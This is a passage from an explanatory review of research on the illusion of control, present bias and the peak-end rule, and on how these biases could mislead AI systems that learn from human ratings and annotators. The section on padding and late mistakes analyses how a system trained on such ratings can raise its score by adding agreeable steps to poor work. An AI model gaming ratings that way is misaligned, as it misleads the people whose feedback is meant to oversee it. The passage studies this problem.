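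| One of six numbers with chances from 10% to 60% | Amount bet out of $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| One of six labelled chocolates | Expected satisfaction, 1 to 9 | 7.84 | 6.04 |

None of the confidence intervals in the first nine experiments extended above 0.35 standard deviations, little more than half of Stefan and David's average. Whether people chose before or after the computer drew the winning number also made no difference. In the experiment with real chocolates, another group could either choose for themselves or leave the choice to chance, and 69% left it to chance.

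Klusowski and colleagues take the last two rows as proof that their measures were sensitive enough, but the rows are weaker evidence that the measures could detect small effects. Choosing among the six unequal numbers let a person raise her chance of winning from an average of 35% to 60%, yet choosers bet only five cents more. If bets respond in proportion, an illusion that raised the perceived chance of winning by two or three percentage points would add about half a cent, which these experiments could not have detected.

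Asking people for probabilities did reveal a difference of about that size. In the next four experiments, the computer hid a $1 bonus in one of two, three or four identical boxes. On average, people who had chosen a box estimated its chance of winning to be 2 to 4 percentage points higher than people who had received one at random. With three boxes, the average estimates were 35.6% and 32.1%.

This can arise even if choosing a box doesn't change anyone's beliefs, although it looks like the effect Langer described. Suppose a quarter of people believe from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, and everyone else correctly gives each box a one-in-three chance. When people can choose, those who favor the middle box all take it, so the average estimate for a person's own box is 0.75 × 33.3 + 0.25 × 50 = 37.5%. When the computer assigns boxes at random, only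 a third of that group get the middle box, and the average is 33.3%.

To separate this from a real effect of choosing, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the box each person considered most likely to win, whether or not it was hers. They asked some people to estimate the probabilities before getting a box, some after choosing one and some after receiving one at random. The estimated chance for the box considered most likely to win should be highest among people who have just chosen if choosing creates an illusion, but the same in all three groups if people hold their beliefs beforehand. The first two rows of the table show these predictions for the worked example, assuming that a quarter of choosers would come to believe, because of the illusion, that their box had a 50% chance.

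| | Favourite, before selection | Favourite, after choosing | Favourite, after random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted if choosing creates the illusion | 33.3% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Predicted if people believe it beforehand | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Experiment 16 | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Experiment 17 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

In both experiments, people who had just chosen gave their favourite no higher a chance than the other groups did. Although the instructions said that every box had an equal chance, 33% of people in the first experiment and about a quarter in the second gave unequal odds before anyone had chosen.

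A weakness of these two experiments is that the difference between chosen and random boxes they were meant to explain had shrunk to one percentage point or less and was not statistically significant. But in the earlier experiments, where the difference was larger, people who had chosen did not rate their favourite significantly higher either. Together, the results are strong evidence that choosing reveals false beliefs but does little to create them.

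Clark and Wohl accept this but wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues have refuted a straw man. People who buy lottery tickets often choose family birthdays, or avoid sequences such as 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they think them less likely to win. In both cases the belief comes before the choice. Clark and Wohl consider this close to Langer's view that choice is one of many things that can amplify an almost magical belief. This is a much weaker claim than the usual reading of the lottery study, in which choosing itself produces the illusion of control.

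Some studies still find a difference. *Opioidergic and dopaminergic manipulation of gambling tendencies*, a drug study of male recreational gamblers, reports that the men rated their chances of winning much higher when they chose their icon than when the computer chose it. Regular gamblers may well be more prone to the illusion than people who answer surveys online. But the men may also have picked icons they already thought lucky, which comparing the two ratings cannot rule out.

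### Superstition and unequal odds

*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the three-box experiment with a much larger sample of 3,064 people in the United States, so a difference between Austrians and Americans cannot account for the result. The share who gave unequal odds was 20.7% before selection, 22.0% after choosing a box and 22.2% after receiving one at random. Monson and colleagues calculate that the figures for the last two groups are 50 times as likely if choosing has no effect as if it has one. With about a thousand people in each group, the experiment could still have missed a difference of three percentage points.

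Superstition was a much better predictor. Participants used a five-point scale to rate eleven statements about topics such as fate, horoscopes and lucky numbers. After adjusting for the other factors, each extra point on the total raised the odds of giving unequal probabilities by 9%, so someone who scored ten points higher had more than twice the odds. Monson and colleagues call these beliefs passive superstition, because a person who trusts her horoscope does not think she controls anything. More superstitious people also gave higher estimates for their own box even when the computer had picked it for them.

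Having gambled in the past year made no difference by itself. Compared with non-gamblers, people with signs of a serious gambling problem had 1.78 times the odds, while those who gambled without such signs had 0.66 times the odds. This is some evidence that an artificial task with three boxes measures beliefs that matter in casinos.

Careless answers could explain part of these correlations. Most people score low on superstition and on symptoms of problem gambling, so someone who answers at random will score relatively high on both, and will probably also give unequal odds. Monson and colleagues excluded people who failed a simple comprehension check, but they note that poor data might be why 24% of the sample counted as at-risk or high-risk gamblers. Carelessness would not explain the main result, since it should be equally common in all three groups.

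The task also lasted only a moment, and people did little but click on a box. Neither group of researchers tested Langer's other three features (competition, familiarity and involvement), so these may still create an illusion of control even if choice does not.

### Early wins, buttons and lights

A different experiment has replicated better. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth asked people to predict coin tosses and secretly arranged when they would be right. Everyone was right the same number of times, but those who were right more often near the beginning thought they were better at predicting tosses. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2023), Eben and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 289 people and again found that early successes raised people's estimates of their ability. The largest difference was 0.49 standard deviations, smaller than in the original. FORRT lists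 this replication as successful and a companion study as mixed, although that study also reproduced the effect of early successes.

Early success does not produce the strongest sense of control in every task. Ejova and colleagues (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, studied 334 people and found that they felt most in control when their rate of success rose over time. The two results may be compatible. Someone who thinks of the task as a test of talent may decide after a few tosses whether they have it, while someone who expects to learn will take improvement as a sign of growing skill. The order of successes can therefore affect how much control people think they have, even when the total stays the same.

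Other experiments ask people to judge whether a button controls a light. A sensible measure of control compares two probabilities:

control = P(light if pressed) − P(light if not pressed)

Suppose the light comes on 75% of the time whatever a person does, and she presses the button on 80 of 100 occasions. She will see the light follow her press about 60 times. The light will also come on about 15 of the 20 times she doesn't press, and this equal rate is the evidence that the button does nothing. Those 20 occasions are easy to overlook, and if she presses every time, she never sees what happens when she doesn't.

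Experiments since the 1960s have found that the more often a light comes on, the more control people claim over it, even though they have none. In a similar example from *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events*, people press one of two keys to make a happy face appear. They report some control if the face appears 75% of the time whichever key they press, and little or none if it appears 25% of the time. Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013) write in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* that the standard task of this kind produces the illusion in most people under certain conditions. They found a stronger illusion in pathological gamblers than in a comparison group.

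The illusion of control also occurs outside gambling tasks. Clark and Wohl mention an experiment in which people with gambling problems watched a series of imaginary patients and overestimated how well a new medicine worked. They also report that instructions to think analytically reduced the illusion. Slot machine makers use the illusion by giving some machines a button that stops the reels, although the machine has already determined the result when the reels start to spin. A player who presses the button just before a win can have a convincing sense of having caused it.

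In all these experiments people had no control, so any mistake about how much they had was an overestimate. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) therefore included people who had some control. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes the task, in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. When clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, people overestimated their control. When it worked 85% of the time, they underestimated their control, and when it always worked, they judged their control correctly.

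Gino and colleagues conclude that people estimate their control imperfectly but do not always overestimate it. Someone unsure of her estimate might reasonably adjust it towards the middle of the scale. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people similarly adjust a vague impression of a sum of money towards the sums they usually see. If she moved her estimate 30% of the way towards 50%, she would estimate 15% control as 25.5%, and 85% as 74.5%. This rule doesn't explain why people were accurate at 100%, although they may have had little doubt about a button that never failed.

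The study needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily. Other researchers alleged that data in several of Francesca Gino's papers had been manipulated, which she denies. Some of her co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors, a site that records who collected the data for their joint work. The site has a page for this paper, as it does for many others, which is not in itself evidence of a problem.

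### Unrealistic optimism

People might also be too optimistic about events they don't try to control. People asked to compare their risk of misfortunes such as illness or divorce with the average person's typically say theirs is below average, which psychologists call unrealistic optimism. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, a meta-analysis of 27 samples, found that people were more optimistic when they thought they had more control over the event. This optimism need not be an error, because someone who never drinks before driving has some control over her risk of an accident and is safer than average.

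In 2011, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn raised the more basic objection that an unbiased group can produce the same answers. Suppose that five people in a hundred will get a certain disease and that everyone knows whether they will be one of them. The average risk is 5%. Ninety-five people are 5 percentage points below it and five are 95 points above it, so the differences cancel. But researchers usually collect answers on a short scale, for example from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). If the ninety-five answer −1 and the five answer +3, the average is −0.8, and the group looks optimistic although nobody has made a mistake.

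Small samples make the problem worse. In a group of 20, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that no one will get the disease, in which case everyone is right to say "below average". Harris and Hahn also noted that people overestimate rare risks, and may do so more for the average person, about whom they know less, than for themselves, which would also look like optimism.

James Shepperd, Neil Weinstein and two colleagues replied in 2013 that these criticisms apply mainly to one of four ways of measuring optimism, which averages how members of a group rate their own risk against other people's. Researchers can instead compare a person's estimate with a calculation of that person's risk, or a group's predictions with what happens to its members. If 10% of a group expect to divorce and 40% do, a short response scale can't explain the difference. The reply is convincing on this point, but much of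 the evidence that nearly everyone is optimistic comes from the comparisons that Harris and Hahn criticised. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, and it probably varies a good deal from one event to another.

### Which illusion to model

There is little reason to design a learner to assume that people become more confident whenever they get to choose. In the three-box experiments, that assumption would be wrong both for the large majority, who gave equal odds, and for the minority who did not. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will bet more on it whether she or the computer picks it, and getting to choose between the other two will not make her more confident. The learner should model such a belief as one about the option, and only for people who show signs of holding it.

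There is better evidence that people believe they control a good outcome when it is merely frequent, and a learner could mistake this belief for a preference. Suppose a shopping assistant finds an $8 discount on 75% of orders, and a user spends two minutes refreshing the page before each order because she wrongly thinks this helps. A learner that assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she enjoys refreshing pages, and a helper that acts on this inference will leave the chore to her. If she thinks the chance of a discount would fall to 50% without refreshing, she is spending two minutes for an expected gain of 0.25 × $8 = $2. Her behaviour then shows only that she values two minutes at no more than $2.

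Watching her place more orders will not show which account is right if she refreshes every time. The assistant could ask her why she refreshes, or let her see how often discounts appear on orders she has not refreshed. If she then stops refreshing, she was doing it to get the discount.

A person under the illusion of control misjudges how much her action changes the outcome, so a model of the bias needs both the probability she assigns to the outcome if she acts and the probability she assigns to it if she does not. Chan and colleagues' formulas for the illusion of control and optimism do not compare these two probabilities.

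Correcting the belief may not always help people. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which people with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can set off intense anxiety. Those who believed they could reduce the gas with a dial panicked less, although the dial did nothing. A helper that took the dial away because it didn't work would have made them worse off.

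## Choices and ratings over time: hyperbolic discounting and duration neglect

A person can know the odds exactly and still choose inconsistently, because what she wants may depend on how soon she will get it. For example, she plans on Sunday to go to the gym on Monday evening, but when the time comes she stays home, although she has learned nothing new. Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate would change the plan only in response to new information.

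### Exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting and present bias

Constant discounting is also called exponential discounting, because each further day of delay takes the same percentage off a reward's value. The usual formula for hyperbolic discounting is the one that Evans and colleagues built into their learner:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay).

With k at 0.25 per day, the first day of waiting removes 20% of a reward's value and the thirty-first removes less than 3%.

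Economists often use a simpler version called present bias. A present-biased person discounts at a constant rate but also multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by a single factor, b. (Economists usually write b as β, which would be easy to confuse with the rationality parameter.) A b of 1 means no present bias. The table shows what four payments are worth today under each kind of discounting.

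| Payment | Exponential, 5% a day | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 per day | Present bias, b = 0.8 and no other discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 today | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $110 tomorrow | $105 | $88 | $88 |
| $100 in 30 days | $23.1 | $11.8 | $80 |
| $110 in 31 days | $24.2 | $12.6 | $88 |

The exponential discounter prefers the $110 in both choices. The hyperbolic discounter and the present-biased person take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but plan to wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away. If they can revise that plan, the hyperbolic discounter switches to the $100 once it is less than six days away, and the present-biased person switches on the day it is due.

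A k of 0.25 keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too high for longer delays, since it makes $100 in a year worth about $1 now. Someone who is indifferent between $500 now and $550 in a year has a k of only 0.0003 per day, so she would gladly wait a day for an extra $10. A single hyperbola therefore has trouble describing someone who is impatient about today but patient about next year, though present bias describes such a person easily.

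### Choosing between dated sums of money

The simplest test offers people a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, then delays both by the same amount. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) describes a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma with imaginary money. When people could have $50 immediately or $55 in four weeks, 82% chose the $50. When the dates were 26 and 30 weeks away, only 37% did. As with the Allais choices, random error can't explain why the majority switched from one option to the other.

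In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries similar questions, again with imaginary money. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere chose between sums about as large relative to local incomes. The researchers then adjusted the delayed sum in later questions based on each person's answers. They counted people as present-biased if they refused to wait a year for the larger sum when the smaller one was immediate, but would wait when both payments were a year further away.

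Some people in every country showed this pattern, though most did not. Present bias was one of four main anomalies in the study, and the most common appeared in only 40.1% of participants. Such rates are hard to interpret, because someone who answers one pair of questions at random will look present-biased a quarter of the time.

The measure also misses present bias in very impatient people, who take the earlier payment both times. This probably explains why participants in countries with high inflation discounted more but were less often present-biased. If prices may double within a year, it is sensible to take the earlier payment in both choices.

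The most common anomaly was discounting gains and losses at different rates. For example, a person might prefer receiving $500 now to receiving $550 in a year, but also prefer paying $500 now to paying $550 in a year. Others were more patient with large sums than with small ones. A learner that estimated one discount rate from small gains would therefore misjudge how some people value future bills or pensions.

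### Why effort shows more present bias than money

Money is a poor test of present bias because theories of discounting concern when people enjoy or suffer something, not when they receive a payment. Someone with savings who is offered $100 today or $110 in a month can choose the $110 and spend $100 of her savings in the meantime. Her choice then depends more on the return she can get elsewhere than on her impatience. Unpleasant work avoids this problem because she feels the effort when she does it.

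Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, directly compared people's choices over time about work and about money. Participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrived, and a companion study used money instead. Choices about money were almost consistent over time, but people put off more work when it was imminent than they had planned to. Those who did so most were more likely to want a binding commitment to their original plan.

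Both parts used the convex time budget, in which a person can split a total between two dates instead of choosing one or the other. The experimenter varies the exchange rate, so that putting off one task today might mean doing 1.25 tasks next week. From many such splits, researchers can estimate b together with the ordinary discount rate and the curvature of the person's utility.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates of b from 28 articles that used this method. In the 2019 version, the average was 0.98 or 0.99 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort, depending on the statistical model. A later review, *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* by Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang, covered 86 studies with a wider range of methods and found more present bias. The last column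 of the table ignores ordinary discounting.

| Meta-analysis | What people allocated or received | Average b | Later amount that matches 100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.98 | 102 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.88 | 114 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Money | 0.94 | 107 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Anything except money | 0.75 | 133 |

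The figure of 0.75 includes food and other things people consume, for which present bias was stronger than for effort. Its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 0.86, and the review found no sign that researchers had reported these results selectively.

There is less evidence on effort. Imai and colleagues had only 24 estimates from nine studies, and they found signs that researchers were more likely to report results that showed present bias. One correction for this raised the average b for effort to 0.99, which leaves almost no bias, while two others gave 0.90 and 0.93. People most likely have a modest present bias for effort, but this isn't well established.

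Some of the difference between money and effort may come from what counts as "now". Many experimenters delayed even the earliest payment until some hours after the session, so that both payments would be equally inconvenient to collect. Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies that paid people before they left. *How Soon is Now?* tested this on 494 people in Kenya, paying some straight after the session and others at the close of the business day, and found clear present bias with the immediate payments. Imai and colleagues also mention an experiment on effort in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced the bias.

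Poverty may matter too. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022) found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. Students who can save or borrow little may well spend money as soon as they get it. If so, their choices about when to receive money are also choices about when to enjoy what it buys. The students' answers also predicted how much alcohol they drank and how well they did at school.

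### Paydays, savings accounts and gyms

Present bias should also appear in everyday life, most clearly when people restrict their own future choices. Someone who discounts at a constant rate has no reason to impose a penalty on herself.

In *Self-Control at Work*, a field experiment by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan, data-entry workers could choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target and gave them nothing extra if they reached it. Some workers chose it, and it raised their output. Output also rose by 8% over the week as payday approached. Constant discounting could explain that rise only with a discount rate of 4% a day, which would make $1 million in a year worth less than $1 today. The workers whose output rose most towards payday were the most likely to choose the penalty contract. This link grew stronger with experience, as you would expect if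 people gradually learn about their own weaknesses.

In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered customers an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or savings goal they had set. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of the customers offered it opened one.

The best-known evidence on gyms comes from Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, who studied the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They may have expected to go more often than they did, or wanted each visit to be free on the day, when they would be most tempted to stay at home. Both explanations involve present bias. But some members may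 have overestimated their free time, which is ordinary optimism rather than present bias.

Demand for commitment is also less clear evidence than it looks. In an experiment with 1,248 gym members, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered contracts that rewarded going to the gym more often and contracts that rewarded going less often. About half the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They can't have needed protection from both temptations, so many must have misunderstood the offer or agreed without much thought. If a user asks once to be held to a plan, an assistant should not take that as proof that she considers her later choices mistaken.

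### Distrust, uncertainty and hard arithmetic

People might also take money early because they doubt that the later payment will arrive. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the experimenter will never send a promised payment, however short the delay. To her, $110 tomorrow is worth $88, and she will choose as if b were 0.8. Experimenters therefore hand out business cards and pay everyone part of the participation fee on each of the two dates. Imai and colleagues consider distrust a minor problem in well-run studies. It is even less of a problem in effort experiments like Reddinger's, where everyone who finishes gets the same bonus however they divide the work.

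Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the size of a risk can produce the hyperbolic formula exactly. Suppose a reward faces the same risk of disappearing every day, but the person doesn't know how large that risk is. If her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the reward's expected value is amount / (1 + k × delay). If k is 0.25, she will prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

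Yet she will never break her plan. If both payments are still on offer after 30 days, she has learned that the risk is probably small, so $110 tomorrow is now worth about $107 to her and she waits for it. Researchers who ask about both pairs of dates on one day cannot distinguish her from someone who will give in when the time comes. Keren and Roelofsma's questions and those of Ruggeri and colleagues have this weakness. Experiments that return to the same people later, such as those by Augenblick and colleagues, are much better evidence.

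Present bias could also come partly from the attraction to certainty that Allais found in choices between gambles, because an immediate reward is usually the only one that is quite certain. Keren and Roelofsma asked some people the same questions with only a 50% chance of receiving the money. The share who preferred the earlier $50 was 39% when it was immediate and 33% when it was 26 weeks away, so present bias almost disappeared.

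Reddinger points out that most experiments on effort have this uncertainty, because each person makes many choices and the experimenter carries out only one. He had workers count the zeros in rows of digits and divide 360 rows between one Wednesday and the next. They decided two days ahead and again on the first Wednesday. When each decision had a 10% chance of being carried out, b was 0.895, close to the usual figure. When workers knew that their choice on the first Wednesday would be carried out, b was 0.281, which means they would do 3.6 rows next week to avoid one today.

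If this result replicates, the usual experiments greatly underestimate how strongly people favor the present when they face a real temptation. Replication is needed because the estimate is far below the averages in both meta-analyses and rests on little data from each person. Only one choice per worker could be certain to count on the day.

A third explanation is that people find delayed payments hard to value. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by removing the delay, much as Oprea had removed the risk from lotteries. People valued an immediate payment of "$50 shrunk 12 times", which lost 4% of its remaining value each time, instead of $50 in 12 months. The right answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, however patient a person is.

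People made the same errors as with real delays, undervaluing payments that shrank a few times and overvaluing payments that shrank many times. In the 2024 version, Enke and colleagues report that fitting the usual model to these answers gives a b of 0.85, which would normally count as strong present bias. People who made larger errors also tended to discount real delays more hyperbolically (correlation 0.34), while those who were confident in their answers about real delays discounted them nearly exponentially. Describing the sums or dates with complicated expressions made people discount more hyperbolically.

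Someone who pays little attention to the length of a delay will produce this pattern even if she has no special liking for the present. If she values $50 at $25 whether it shrinks once or 24 times, her answer is far too low after one shrinking, when the correct value is $48, and too high after 24, when it is $18.77. As with Oprea's lotteries, some of these answers may come from carelessness rather than difficult arithmetic, but in either case the hyperbolic pattern would not be a preference.

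Enke and colleagues find that a test avoids this problem if the experimenter delays both payments by the same amount. The interval between the payments stays the same, so insensitivity to its length should affect both answers equally. The comparisons by Ruggeri and by Keren and Roelofsma use this design. The evidence therefore supports some present bias, strongest for things people consume, but gives little reason to believe that people discount money along a smooth hyperbolic curve.

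### When to ask for a rating

A learner can confuse present bias with a settled preference if it always asks at the same moment. Suppose a coding assistant can ask the user a dozen questions before it starts work. Answering them takes 10 units of effort now and saves her 12 units of trouble tomorrow. If her b is 0.75, the saving feels worth only 9 now, so she tells the assistant to start without asking them. If it asks about next week's job instead, both the effort and the saving are in the future, so they feel like 7.5 and 9, and she prefers to answer the questions.

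A learner that assumes b is 1 will infer from her first answer that the questions save her less than 10 units of trouble, and from her second that they save her more. With enough choices of both kinds it can estimate b, but it still has to decide which answer to follow. Two reasons to follow her answer about next week are that she gives the same answer about any job except the one in front of her, and that some people pay to bind themselves to such plans. A reason not to is that people who discount this way often don't regard it as an error.

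For many jobs, the developer could avoid the question by asking people afterwards, when the effort and the saving are both in the past and present bias no longer favours either. But people make different errors when they look back on an experience.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a 1993 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues had people put a hand into painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still found painful, but less so. When people were then allowed to choose which trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain in total.

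Kahneman and Barbara Fredrickson had found something similar with short films. According to *From Experience to Memory*, viewers moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant each moment was, and later rated the film as a whole. The best predictors of the overall rating were the most extreme moment and the last one. This is called the peak-end rule. In its simplest form, the overall rating is the average of the ratings for those two moments. Because the rule leaves out how long an experience lasts, it is consistent with duration neglect.

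Both patterns appeared in a 1996 hospital study by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman, in which 154 patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Patients' later judgements of the total pain correlated with its peak and its level in the last three minutes. Those who had long procedures did not remember them as especially bad.

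These patients differed in many ways besides their final minutes, so Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman followed up with an experiment. In a random half of 682 patients, doctors ended the examination by leaving the instrument still for a short while, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. This modestly reduced how unpleasant patients rated the whole experience, to 4.4 out of 10 against 4.9 for the others, and made them slightly more likely to come back for another examination.

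### How well the rule holds up

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 estimates and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and people's overall ratings. The first moment and the least intense moment predicted ratings less well. Duration had essentially no effect.

However, the plain average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well as the peak and the end did. The two measures are hard to separate, since an experience with a terrible peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too. Neither measure depends on how long the experience lasted, so the meta-analysis is stronger evidence for duration neglect than for any special influence of peaks and endings.

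Three imaginary runs of a household robot show that the difference matters for a learner. Each number is the owner's annoyance in one minute, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Run | Annoyance in each minute | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 8, 7, 4, 2 | 21 | 5.25 | 5 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 18 | 3 | 8 |

An owner who adds up every moment likes A best because it annoyed her least in total. An owner who follows the peak-end rule likes B best, even though B is just A plus two more annoying minutes, like the longer cold-water trial. An owner who averages the moments likes C best, but C comes last under the peak-end rule because its one bad minute was both the worst and the final one.

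Real raters probably mix these rules. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people reported their effort during a long, demanding mental task and then rated the task as a whole. The average, peak and end levels of effort each helped predict the overall rating, but the total did not.

The peak-end rule also has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a 2026 study, reviews evidence that peaks and endings lose their influence between three and seven weeks after an event, when people rely more on their general knowledge of such events. When people rate a whole day, the best predictor of their rating is the average of the day's moments, weighted by how long each lasted, and they largely ignore how the day ended. Mah and Bernstein concluded that the rule has little or no effect on how people judge small, simple pleasures. The best evidence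 for the rule comes from short, intense and mostly unpleasant episodes that people rate soon afterwards.

### Padding and late mistakes

Most methods that learn from feedback on long sequences assume that a person's rating reflects the sum of the rewards at each step. If the robot's owner follows the peak-end rule, she will report an annoyance of 7.5 for run A and 5 for run B. The runs are identical for the first two minutes, so the learner will estimate that the last two minutes of B reduced her total annoyance by 2.5 points, when they increased it by 6. Training on this estimate will teach the robot to follow every unpleasant job with a milder nuisance.

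Duration neglect alone has a similar effect, because an owner who averages also prefers B to A. A system that learns from such ratings gains little by finishing quickly, and it can improve its score by adding easy, agreeable steps to poor work. Under the peak-end rule, it also has a strong incentive to avoid mistakes near the end but little incentive to avoid moderate irritations in the middle, because they don't affect the rating.

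Even with the exact rule, a learner could not work backwards from an overall rating to those moments in the middle. It would need ratings of shorter segments. Someone who rates the last two minutes of run B separately will report some annoyance, which shows that those minutes made the run worse. The learner has to multiply each segment's rating by the segment's length before adding them up, since a rater may neglect duration within a segment too. One could also ask the rater whether she would have preferred the robot to stop two minutes earlier.

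Duration neglect is not always a mistake, though. A person who rates a two-hour film as highly as a three-hour one may be judging quality, and so has no reason to rate the longer film higher. A learner that multiplied her rating by the running time would recommend very long films. A few extra minutes of discomfort during a colonoscopy may also be worthwhile if they leave the patient with a less unpleasant memory and she returns for an examination that could save her life. The developer has to decide whether a rating should measure the total experience, its typical quality or the memory of it, and word the question to match.

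It is unclear how far these findings apply to annotators. The people in these experiments were rating their own pain or effort, whereas someone who judges a recording of a robot feels neither and can replay the middle. Someone who judges a written transcript can also reread it. The risk is probably greatest for raters who watch a long run once and then give it a single score, since their situation is closer to that of Kahneman's film viewers.

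## Studies of people who give feedback to AI systems

Nearly all the evidence on these biases comes from people choosing for themselves, with their own money, effort or comfort at stake. Annotators instead judge what an AI system has written or done, usually on someone else's behalf. Researchers have only recently begun to test how much of the laboratory evidence applies to annotators.

Studies of people who give feedback to AI systems don't seem to have tested most of the biases on Chan and colleagues' list. No published study appears to have directly measured loss aversion, scope insensitivity, present bias or the illusion of control in this group. Papers on RLHF often mention such biases anyway. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, for example, names myopia, framing, anchoring and scope insensitivity as influences on annotators. This is a reasonable guess, since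 annotators are people. But many of the original effects changed size or vanished when experimenters altered a list of bets or replaced a number with a photograph, and judging a chatbot's answer differs from the original tasks much more than those variations did.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) is probably the closest thing to a test of loss aversion. It compares how well prospect theory and the noisy-rational model describe people who work alongside robots. In one example, a driver approaches a yellow light. If braking is the best choice, the noisy-rational model predicts that she will most likely brake, while prospect theory allows for a driver who tends to take the risk. However, the driver in this example is choosing her own action rather than rating a robot's.

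*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) comes closer to the annotator's situation. People trained a virtual dog by rating each of its steps on a slider. The researchers scripted the dog's moves so that different people saw the same step after different earlier behaviour. People tended to rate the step positively if the dog had behaved badly before and negatively otherwise. They seem to have judged it against a reference point, counting it as progress or a lapse depending on what they had come to expect. The result doesn't show loss aversion, which would require a lapse to weigh more than equal progress. But this dependence on the dog's history is still a problem for a learner that assigns each step a fixed reward.

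Some biases are specific to feedback. Besides the familiar preference for long answers, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a tendency to give more positive than negative ratings, and ratings that shift with the order of the items. The tendency towards positive ratings cancels out when people compare two answers. But if people rate each step a robot takes slightly too highly, the robot can increase its total reward by taking more steps.

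### Swapping people's answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapts an experiment from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In the original 2005 experiment, participants picked one of two photographed faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photo and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed the switch 87% of the time.

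Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public RLHF dataset. After choosing the better answer, participants sometimes had to justify their choice on a new page, which showed a single answer labeled as the one they had selected. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. The 95% confidence interval is 86% to 94%, but this is probably a little too narrow because some people were more alert than others. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps, compared with about 34 expected if everyone had the same 9% chance of objecting to each swap.

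What people wrote about the swapped answers is more revealing than the headline figure. In 42 cases, they praised something that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then commended the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. But in 69 cases the justification matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered their reasons without noticing that the text had changed. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either answer. (Language models did this sorting, and Wu checked their classifications.)

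Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a developer, who receives the same data either way.

Wu takes the result as evidence that annotators' preferences are unstable, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. Participants chose before the swap, and a person can choose sensibly between two unfamiliar texts and then forget which was which. In ordinary annotation, moreover, nobody replaces the chosen answer, and many platforms keep both answers on the screen. The result does support the narrower conclusion that asking annotators to confirm or explain their earlier choices is a poor way to catch mistakes in the data. Wu mentions one such mistake, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that changed which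 answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. Someone found it by manual inspection months after the dataset's release.

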